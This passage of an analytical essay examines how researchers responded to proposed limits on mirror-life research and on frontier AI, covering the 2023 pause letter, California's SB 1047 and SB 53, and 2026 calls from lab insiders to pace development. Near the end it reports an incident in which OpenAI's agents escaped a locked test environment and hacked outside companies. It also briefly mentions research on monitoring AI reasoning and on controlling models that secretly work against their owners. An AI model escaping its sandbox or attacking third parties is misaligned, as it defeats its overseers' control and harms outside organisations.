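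Other critics doubt the danger itself. Some point out that glycans, the sugars that coat cells, occur naturally in both left-handed and right-handed forms, and that immune systems can recognise both. Immune systems might therefore detect a whole mirror bacterium more easily than a mirror protein alone. Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* describes modelling in which natural cells outcompete mirror cells in the wild. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382 on my list" of threats to the human race.

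The signatories had already accepted that mirror bacteria might be worse at finding food, but thought that freedom from predators could make up for it. Esvelt told Ornes that nobody had seriously tried to refute the worst case. That understates the point about glycans, which bears directly on whether immune systems would fail. Fady, who wants tighter limits, says the evidence on immunity is less certain than the evidence that antibiotics would fail. His centre has drawn up experiments that could improve the evidence on immunity without bringing anyone closer to mirror life. Zhu and other critics also want more evidence.

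The dispute with the greatest practical stakes is about mirror ribosomes. Ribosomes are the parts of a cell that build proteins, and a mirror version might produce mirror drugs much faster than chemists can. Adamala and others would stop short of making one, because they think getting from a mirror ribosome to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu, whose group has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome since 2016, believes the gap would still be huge. At the National Academies workshop, Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept one that was never put in a cell.

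### Why so few researchers fought the halt

The halt required little sacrifice. Researchers who changed their minds gave up an ambition and perhaps a grant, but they kept their laboratories and expertise. Adamala and Glass could go on building ordinary cells. A virologist who has to stop an experiment halfway through loses far more than they did. No company had a mirror organism to sell, and no patient was waiting for one.

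The exemption for mirror molecules probably mattered just as much. Zhu counts dozens of groups, some at pharmaceutical companies, that have worked on these molecules over the past three decades. If the signatories had asked them to stop, they would have had money to lose and could have argued on behalf of patients. The dispute over ribosomes suggests how they might have reacted, since it arose where a proposed limit would stop work already under way. Zhu titled his commentary "Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?" The signatories had asked for far less than that, but he had some reason to fear that the limits would spread, since the 2024 article had not singled out ribosomes.

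Zhu may object because his own research is at risk, or because he knows better than most people how hard it is to make these molecules. These reasons are hard to separate because the people who know most about a technique have usually built their careers on it. Cuéllar and colleagues, including Relman, warn that some scientists may have "vested interests" in lines of research that would make mirror bacteria possible. The warning is fair, but repeating it often could easily turn an honest critic into an opponent.

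The warning was harder to dismiss because researchers in the field led it. Nobody could say that Adamala didn't understand synthetic biology, and she said she was embarrassed not to have seen the danger first. But their leadership can't be the whole explanation, because scientists also led the 1974 voluntary pause on recombinant DNA, and several of them were fighting Congress three years later. Flu researchers called their own pause in 2012 and ended it after a year. In both fields, people had experiments they badly wanted to do. With mirror life, the researchers' leadership may have helped most because they knew the field well enough to propose limits that left nearly everyone's current work alone.

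The case is much weaker evidence of how researchers would respond to being forced to stop. The molecular biologists of the 1970s became angriest when a city and then the Senate tried to regulate them, and no legislature has yet tried to regulate mirror biologists. The signatories did invite new laws, which Paul Berg and his colleagues never wanted, but this was easy for them because they had already stopped the work those laws would forbid. No one has surveyed the chemists who make mirror molecules, so any resentment among those who haven't written to Nature would be hard to see.

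The signatories have kept much of their influence. They advise the fund that proposed the National Academies workshop, and the WHO's guide closely follows their analysis. They lost little goodwill because almost nobody had reason to resist when they asked for a halt. A ban on mirror ribosomes would be a harder test of their influence, because it would stop research that Zhu's group has pursued for a decade.

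## The AI pause letter and the California safety bill, 2023 to 2025

The scientists who gave up mirror life had barely started on it, whereas AI researchers who agree to slow down have to stop work that is well under way and pays some of them extremely well. In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to pause their most powerful projects for six months, and none did. The next year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest AI developers to guard against catastrophes, but the governor vetoed it. AI researchers argued on both sides of the letter and the bill.

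### What AI researchers say they want

In October 2023, seven months after the letter, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 675 of the respondents which speed of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred speed | Share of answers |
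|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35 per cent of respondents wanted slower progress and 38 per cent wanted faster. Respondents were told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so they didn't have to worry about careful labs falling behind reckless ones. A real pause would raise that worry, so it would probably have less support.

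Only 15 per cent of the people contacted for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) took part, although the organisers offered $50. The later journal version, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. People who worry about AI may still have been more likely to answer.

The same team had run a similar survey in 2022, before the letter, so the results can be roughly compared. In 2023, 70 per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, slightly more than the year before. The share who saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48 to 38 per cent, but answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly changed. If the letter had put researchers off safety as a subject, these figures should all have fallen.

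Researchers who want slower progress do not necessarily trust the people who campaign for it. In the 2023 survey, 55 per cent of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. The question did not specify whose concerns were meant, and Grace and colleagues suspect that respondents were thinking of the general public. An older survey, reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021), covered trust directly. Machine learning researchers had a good deal of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, and less in technology companies, but they were not asked about the safety community.

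*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of AI experts in which 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17 per cent agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. Safety researchers firmly rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, giving it an average of 1.57 on a five-point scale, while academics and engineers averaged above 3. Yet all three groups rejected the claim that safety work wastes time about equally. Many engineers evidently think safety researchers exaggerate the risks but still value their work.

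Researchers are less supportive of an outright halt. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, two thirds of them academics, for a report in March 2025. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Some of these opponents may have thought a pause impossible rather than undesirable, since RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* describes the majority as either opposing one or believing that nobody could enforce it. Respondents could choose which topics to answer (AAAI, 2025), and only 31 per cent answered the questions on robots and other AI with a physical body, so the 70 per cent may come from far fewer than 475 people.

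Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees disagreed over whether governments should set "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. Almost all favoured making companies more open about what they were doing.

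Sandle (2026) reported in November 2026, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This suggests that support has grown since 2023, when the figure was 35 per cent, though the comparison is loose because the earlier question was about AI progress in general. If researchers did become more supportive of slowing, they did so during the years when campaigners were asking for it most loudly. AI also became far more capable in those years, which probably persuaded more of them than any campaign did.

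### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute, which had once told its critics that it did not want to slow AI research, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for advanced AI, and independent experts would check that labs followed them. The letter called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. The pause would not apply to other AI research.

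More than 30,000 people eventually signed the pause letter. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Elon Musk. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with Bengio, did not sign. He told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left Google, which he did that spring.

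Academics did not usually sign such letters. AAAI explains that the field had been through several slumps after promising too much, and had learned to avoid speculating about the future. Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom speculated instead. A good number of leading academics broke with that habit to support the pause.

The objections came from two different groups. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers complained that the letter dwelt on imaginary future minds and ignored harm companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased systems. They were especially annoyed because the letter cited their own work. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) records that critics also accused prominent signatories of trying to hold back competitors for money. Musk had registered his own AI company that same month, which made the charge easy to believe.

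These researchers were angry at the safety community, but they also wanted regulators to force AI companies to document their systems and answer for the results. The letter therefore annoyed potential allies in restraining the labs. This harm is missing from the alienation argument, which is mainly about capabilities researchers. The quarrel has eased somewhat. In the AAAI survey, 56 per cent of respondents to the questions on ethics and safety thought that researchers working on short-term ethical problems and those working on long-term risks should coordinate better. A new association for both groups held its first conference in February 2025, and 700 people attended.

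The other group objected to slowing the research itself. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain who taught many engineers machine learning through his online courses, called the pause a terrible idea. He argued that only governments could make every team stop, and that governments should not halt a technology they do not understand. The letter accepted the first point and so called for governments to step in. The second point is more serious, because a government that cannot tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one will either ban too much or be easy to fool. But officials could have learned a good deal about AI in six months if the labs had been required to explain it to them.

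Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, discussed the letter with Ng in an online broadcast that April. He favoured regulating products that reach the public and saw no point in regulating research and development. Drug regulators draw a similar line, and in AI it would leave scientists free to find out whether the feared capabilities exist. Katja Grace made a related distinction between slowing the start of training and slowing releases in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a Hear This Idea interview from around the same time.

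LeCun's line between research and products works well only if the dangerous systems are the ones companies sell. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to keep models capable of AI research for their own use, and only a fifth expected labs to release them. A law on products would not cover a model that a lab used only to build its successor.

No pause followed the letter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He also said that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, but that the company was not doing so and would not for some time. Nobody released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 in the next six months, but this was because rivals needed longer to catch up, so the letter probably caused no delay.

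### Who had influence after the letter

Eliezer Yudkowsky had worried that connecting AI labs with human extinction would turn the heads of those labs against the safety community. In May 2023, two months after the letter, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed too. The statement did not call for a slowdown, so the executives gave up little by signing, but they could easily have refused to appear beside people who had just tried to halt their work.

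Governments also moved quickly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) lists an American executive order of October 2023 that made developers share safety test results with the government, an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, and new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Ian Hogarth, an investor, wrote in the Financial Times in April 2023 that the race to build godlike AI had to slow down, and by that summer he was running the British effort. Bengio later chaired an international scientific report on AI safety that the summit commissioned.

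It is hard to know how much the letter contributed, because millions of people had tried ChatGPT by then and politicians would have noticed AI without a petition. The appointments do show that people who asked for a slowdown could still be chosen to advise a government. President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day back in office in January 2025 because of an election, not because researchers had complained about the safety community.

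The labs also adopted some of the safeguards the safety community had promoted. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied stronger models to stricter precautions, OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul to do the same. In the earlier break-even example, the campaign did the most damage if angry researchers dropped a safeguard they would otherwise have adopted, but adoption rose after the pause letter. Some companies probably hoped that voluntary promises would prevent a law, in which case pressure for a slowdown helped.

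### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which in California means formally promoting it. The bill was much milder than the pause letter because it would have let companies train any model they liked as long as they took precautions.

The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with some expensive modified versions. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down. Before release, they would have had to test whether it could cause or enable "critical harms", such as a biological attack with mass casualties or a cyberattack doing at least $500 million of damage. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable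 risk of such harm, and the state's Attorney General could have sued developers that broke the rules.

Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Musk supported the bill. Ng and LeCun opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the boom in neural networks. Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it, along with many investors, above all the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. OpenAI argued that Congress should write such rules. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them in August, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

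In September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Musk's xAI wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom in support of the bill. They said that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks and that companies could feasibly test for those risks. The signers were a small share of the companies' staff, and some already worked on safety. But most were publicly contradicting their current or former employer to support a bill that the safety community had helped write.

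### The critics' case against the bill

Li made her case in Fortune that August. Many academics and small companies build on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and she feared that developers would stop releasing these models if they could be blamed for how others used them. She also thought that the duty to shut a model down would scare off programmers who built on it, and that the bill did nothing about bias or fake videos.

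The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it would not have covered a model on someone else's computer. No university was spending $100 million to train a model. Li's point about open-weight models is much stronger. Someone can cheaply strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, and the bill would have required the original developer to take reasonable care against that. Meta, the main American publisher of large open-weight models, might well have kept its biggest ones private, and academics would have lost tools they could not afford to replace. A supporter could answer that the law should stop the release of a model that would help a stranger make a biological weapon. Li and the bill's supporters disagreed mostly about how likely such a model was.

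Ng argued that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI, not the underlying technology. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody would hold its maker responsible for the bomb. This approach is sensible for most uses of AI, since a hospital or a bank can be held responsible for how it uses a model. It works less well for the harms covered by SB 1047, because terrorists won't follow rules about how models may be used. The developer is also the only one who can make the model refuse dangerous requests before it is released.

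LeCun thought fears of catastrophe were premature because existing systems could not really plan or reason. AI has since advanced quickly, and an OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, as Field and colleagues note. LeCun also warned that making developers liable for other people's misuse would stop them from sharing their technology. That concern did not depend on how capable the models were, because a company that believed its model was safe might still have kept it private for fear that a jury would disagree.

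LeCun worked for Meta, and Li had just founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz. Bengio and Hinton had no such financial interest in the bill's defeat, but they had staked their reputations on AI being dangerous. These interests don't affect whether either side's arguments are right.

### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models according to their size and cost. He wrote that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that the bill would burden large models doing harmless work. He then asked Li to help draw up better rules, along with Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who later wrote about mirror life with David Relman.

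At this point the alienation argument looked right. The campaigners had lost, and one of their most eminent critics was advising the governor. Similarly, in Britain, physiologists who had fought the 1876 Act ended up vetting applications under it.

But the advisers' report of June 2025 recommended that companies publish their safety practices, report dangerous incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53. Its sponsors included Encode and Economic Security California Action, two of the groups that had sponsored SB 1047. Anthropic endorsed the new bill, and the other large companies fought it far less than they had fought SB 1047. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

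| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those whose model cost over $100 million and used over 10²⁶ operations | Those whose model used over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Duty not to release a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
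| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 does almost nothing to slow research. It leaves out every provision that could have stopped or delayed a release, and a $1 million fine is small for a billion-dollar company.

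The campaigners did better on influence. They helped to write a law that applies to every frontier lab doing business in California, a year after they lost to most of those labs over SB 1047. The veto of that bill may have helped them, because Newsom had said publicly that he wanted safety rules and would have looked foolish without any. The new law was about disclosure, so it also seemed moderate next to SB 1047, much as peaceful groups seemed moderate next to radical ones in the experiments on radical flanks. And it required the one kind of measure that almost all the researchers supported when Field and colleagues interviewed them, in the same weeks that the bill was moving through the legislature.

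Perhaps campaigners could have had a disclosure law in 2024 if they had asked for one, and wasted a year by not doing so. But OpenAI and Meta had little reason to tolerate such a law before they had seen a bill they liked less, and Li's group might never have existed if there had been no bill to veto.

The fight did make enemies. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI laws. OpenAI also sent legal demands for documents to several non-profit critics, including Encode. This opposition was much larger than the molecular biologists' in 1977, but investors and executives paid for it. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, said publicly that the demands didn't look good, and that saying so might put his career at risk. He ran a team concerned with the company's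 mission, so he was not a typical engineer, but his willingness to speak out suggests that he did not resent the campaigners.

### Whether researchers held a grudge

Ng and LeCun were never allies of the safety community, though their years of scathing criticism make them the obvious candidates for researchers it alienated. According to *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), an interview for the Future of Life Institute, researchers at a series of White House meetings on AI in 2016 were already insisting that nobody should discuss long-term dangers. By then, Ng had compared worrying about those dangers to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At the time, the institute was funding safety research and wasn't asking anyone to stop research.

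Opponents have also kept talking to each other. Digital Watch's *The Dawn of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) describes a Davos panel where Ng argued for responsible development under existing rules and Bengio called for regulation and huge spending on safety. The views of famous researchers may also be a poor guide to those of the profession. Tech Brew (2025) describes a survey of AI researchers whose authors concluded that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out a wide range of views.

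Joint work is better evidence than speeches of whether researchers became adversaries. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and some forty co-authors published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, on checking an AI's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Bengio was a co-author, as was Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research. Two years earlier, Bengio had asked for a halt to Chen's largest projects. Bengio also chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose reviewers included staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies had an interest in how the report portrayed them, so they might have taken part even if they disliked Bengio.

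The main conferences also remained open to safety research. In 2024 the International Conference on Machine Learning gave one of its few speaking slots to a paper from Redwood Research, a safety group, on how to use a model safely even if it is secretly working against its owners. The next year ICLR, another leading conference, gave one of its top awards to a paper on why safety training in chatbots is so shallow. The anonymous reviewers could have marked these papers down without consequences to themselves, much as the cryobiologists had once kept cryonicists out of their societies.

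The evidence from hiring is more mixed. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some staff at the US standards agency, NIST, were threatening to resign over plans to give Paul Christiano a senior job at the new AI Safety Institute. Christiano was a respected alignment researcher and had not led any campaign for a pause. His critics thought his links to effective altruism might compromise the agency's objectivity. He got the job a month later. If the report was accurate, their opposition is the clearest case in AI of scientists turning on a moderate because of his associations.

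In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team that worked on controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, left saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and Anthropic hired him within weeks. The safety community lost influence inside a frontier lab, but the pause letter is an unlikely cause. It is more likely that the loss came from OpenAI's heavy commercial pressure and from the board's attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, when some board members were close to the safety community.

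All of this evidence would miss a researcher who quietly stopped reading safety papers in 2023. Still, open hostility from working researchers, as distinct from their employers, is hard to find, whereas in Berg's field it filled the letters pages.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 a new statement from the Future of Life Institute went much further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Hinton signed this time, along with Bengio, Russell and tens of thousands of others, including Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

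The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults at the same time. According to *Coalition calls for ban on superintelligent AI development amid safety fears*, 64 per cent wanted work on superhuman AI to stop, either permanently or until developers could prove it safe, and 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. A campaign's own poll deserves some suspicion, but *Measuring the Machine* reports that 59 per cent supported the six-month pause in an independent 2023 poll of 2,407 Americans.

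Requiring a scientific consensus would give researchers more say than SB 1047 or the pause letter did. It would also make the ban very hard to lift, since the surveys show that researchers agree on little. Ng or LeCun could fairly complain that their opponents could keep the ban in place just by staying unconvinced. The institute seems to have expected that researchers could be persuaded, which would be odd if it thought they had become enemies.

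No senior leader of a major lab signed, although three of them had signed the 2023 warning about extinction. But nine months later, *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that more than 1,100 people at AI companies had asked for an international way to slow frontier AI down.

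## Calls for slower AI from inside the companies in 2026

The 2023 pause letter came mostly from people outside the companies that would have had to stop. By the end of 2026, the heads of several frontier labs were asking governments to slow them down, and more than 1,300 employees had signed a letter asking for the means to slow development. The alienation argument gave little reason to expect this after three years of campaigning. But the insiders mostly attributed their calls to AI's progress rather than to the campaigners, and their proposals would produce a much shorter delay than the campaigners wanted.

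### The employees' letter

The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signatories warned that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. Competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet had a way to slow them all together. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

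The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development but left open when anyone should use them. The tools would be used "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People could therefore sign while disagreeing about whether AI was already going too fast. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the site that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". OpenAI itself was more cautious. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to slow it down.

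The first signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead research at OpenAI, and Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta AI. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer also signed. Two years earlier, Google, Meta and OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Many of the other signatories, such as Jan Leike, already worked on safety, so their support doesn't show a change of mind. The signatures of Chen, Pachocki and Zhao are better evidence of support beyond the safety community, because these three run the kind of research that a slowdown would affect.

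The list of signatories to *Pacing the Frontier* grew from 1,171 names to 1,386 in a later version. The organisers listed only the people who signed, so the list does not show who refused or why. Google and Meta employ many thousands of engineers, so most of the industry evidently did not sign, though some may never have been asked. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, signed late and added a warning that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

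Willison (2026) discusses the letter alongside another from the same summer, which defended open-weight models and which Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on such models, but repeated his fears about cyber and biological attacks. Open-weight models pose the problem Fei-Fei Li raised over SB 1047. Limiting the frontier labs does little about models that anyone can download and modify, and limiting downloads would anger academics who might otherwise not object to pacing.

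### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly, though they need not stop training them. In the first of his three steps, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments because the law makes some kinds of coordination difficult. The last step was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments.

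VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sam Altman agreed within hours, and that Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. On 29 September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to police themselves.

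Eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to disclose serious incidents and assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

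Amodei still considered a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he announced two voluntary steps by Anthropic. It had delayed pretraining its next model (the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data) by at least six weeks. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

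The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how clever superintelligence becomes relative to people, and wanted labs to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better.

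Altman and Brockman went further than Amodei in fearing that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding, so they thought limits would still be needed after alignment was solved. Yet they also thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and they allowed the limits to change. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. The proposal was still a considerable change for Brockman, who had helped launch a political fund against strict AI laws the year before.

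### How much time the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of how quickly AI might automate AI research to estimate the effect of Amodei's measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic will continue the rest of its research in the meantime.

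In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate how long the waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | Who follows it | Delay estimated by Lifland | Delay to superintelligence estimated by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Not estimated |
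| 14-day wait for each new model | Anthropic, as an experiment | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | Nobody yet | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

The figures for the waiting periods assume that companies keep to them throughout. Those for the longer wait also generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. All the figures are very uncertain, and because both analyses rely on the same model, their agreement doesn't confirm much. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait sets researchers back only a little because they can keep using the best model already cleared for the work, which is only slightly worse.

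Amodei had set a much higher standard in September, when he argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time to advance alignment. A 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) had compared the September plan to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After seeing the 14-day wait, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

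Lifland was less critical of the waiting period, which would at least give companies practice in pacing, but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown that long would probably need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and would resume only if negotiations failed, and then slowly. Pausing before negotiating is close to what many outside campaigners want and what Amodei rejects.

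### Why the insiders changed their minds

Most of the featured comments by signatories give the speed of AI progress or the race between companies as their reason for signing. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI could do and still found the recent pace "a shock". His colleague Stephanie Chan wrote that progress kept surprising her no matter how often she updated her predictions. The comments rarely mention campaigners or friendships with the safety community. However, people don't always know what persuaded them, and someone trying to influence Washington has reason to talk about the technology rather than who first explained the danger.

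Amodei gave two reasons for his September call. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet.

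Amodei still disagreed with the campaigners about the past. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about aligning powerful ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about laboratory work, but the pause letter had also asked labs to write shared safety rules and let independent experts check that they followed them. Amodei's own plan begins with outside evaluators, and the weakness of the 2023 models did not prevent companies from hiring them then.

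Amodei had been harsher in January. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that some of the least sensible voices had risen to the top in 2023 and 2024, using language reminiscent of religion or science fiction and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He wrote that a backlash had clearly been inevitable. The head of a frontier lab was making something like the alienation argument, and he blamed the campaigners for the backlash. Although they had evidently irritated him, he changed his mind and called for a slowdown eight months later, when he thought the evidence had changed.

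Amodei is a poor test of whether friendliness converts researchers, because he was worried about AI's risks long before any campaign and was working on them by 2016, before he helped found Anthropic. His case fits Scott Alexander's argument for alliance better, since Alexander had warned against turning on companies whose leaders already cared about safety. In June 2026, Anthropic openly asked for a way to coordinate a pause worldwide, which no other frontier lab had done before. But it was also building the systems it now wanted to slow, and by its own account Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code.

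In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio wrote that for a long time he had minimised his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that he could go on doing work he loved. ChatGPT changed his mind, and he now wonders whether the world would be better off if he had listened sooner. If his account is right, it took the technology itself, and not just argument, to persuade him. But the warnings gave him something to reconsider when ChatGPT arrived, and he would not have had that if everyone worried about AI had kept quiet.

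The government may also have pushed companies towards wanting rules. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that nobody had noticed for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration began to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, executives who had backed deregulation were calling Trump's ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. A company that expects the government to interfere will often prefer a law it can plan around. This would explain support for regulation in general better than support for limits on the speed of AI development.

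Amodei's September essay came out three days after Time published an article about Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic in protest. Neither of the two reasons Amodei gave has anything to do with Coxon, so the timing alone doesn't show that the essay was a response. It is also impossible to separate the effects of campaigning from those of cooperation, because the safety community did both at once from 2023 onwards.

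### The charge of regulatory capture

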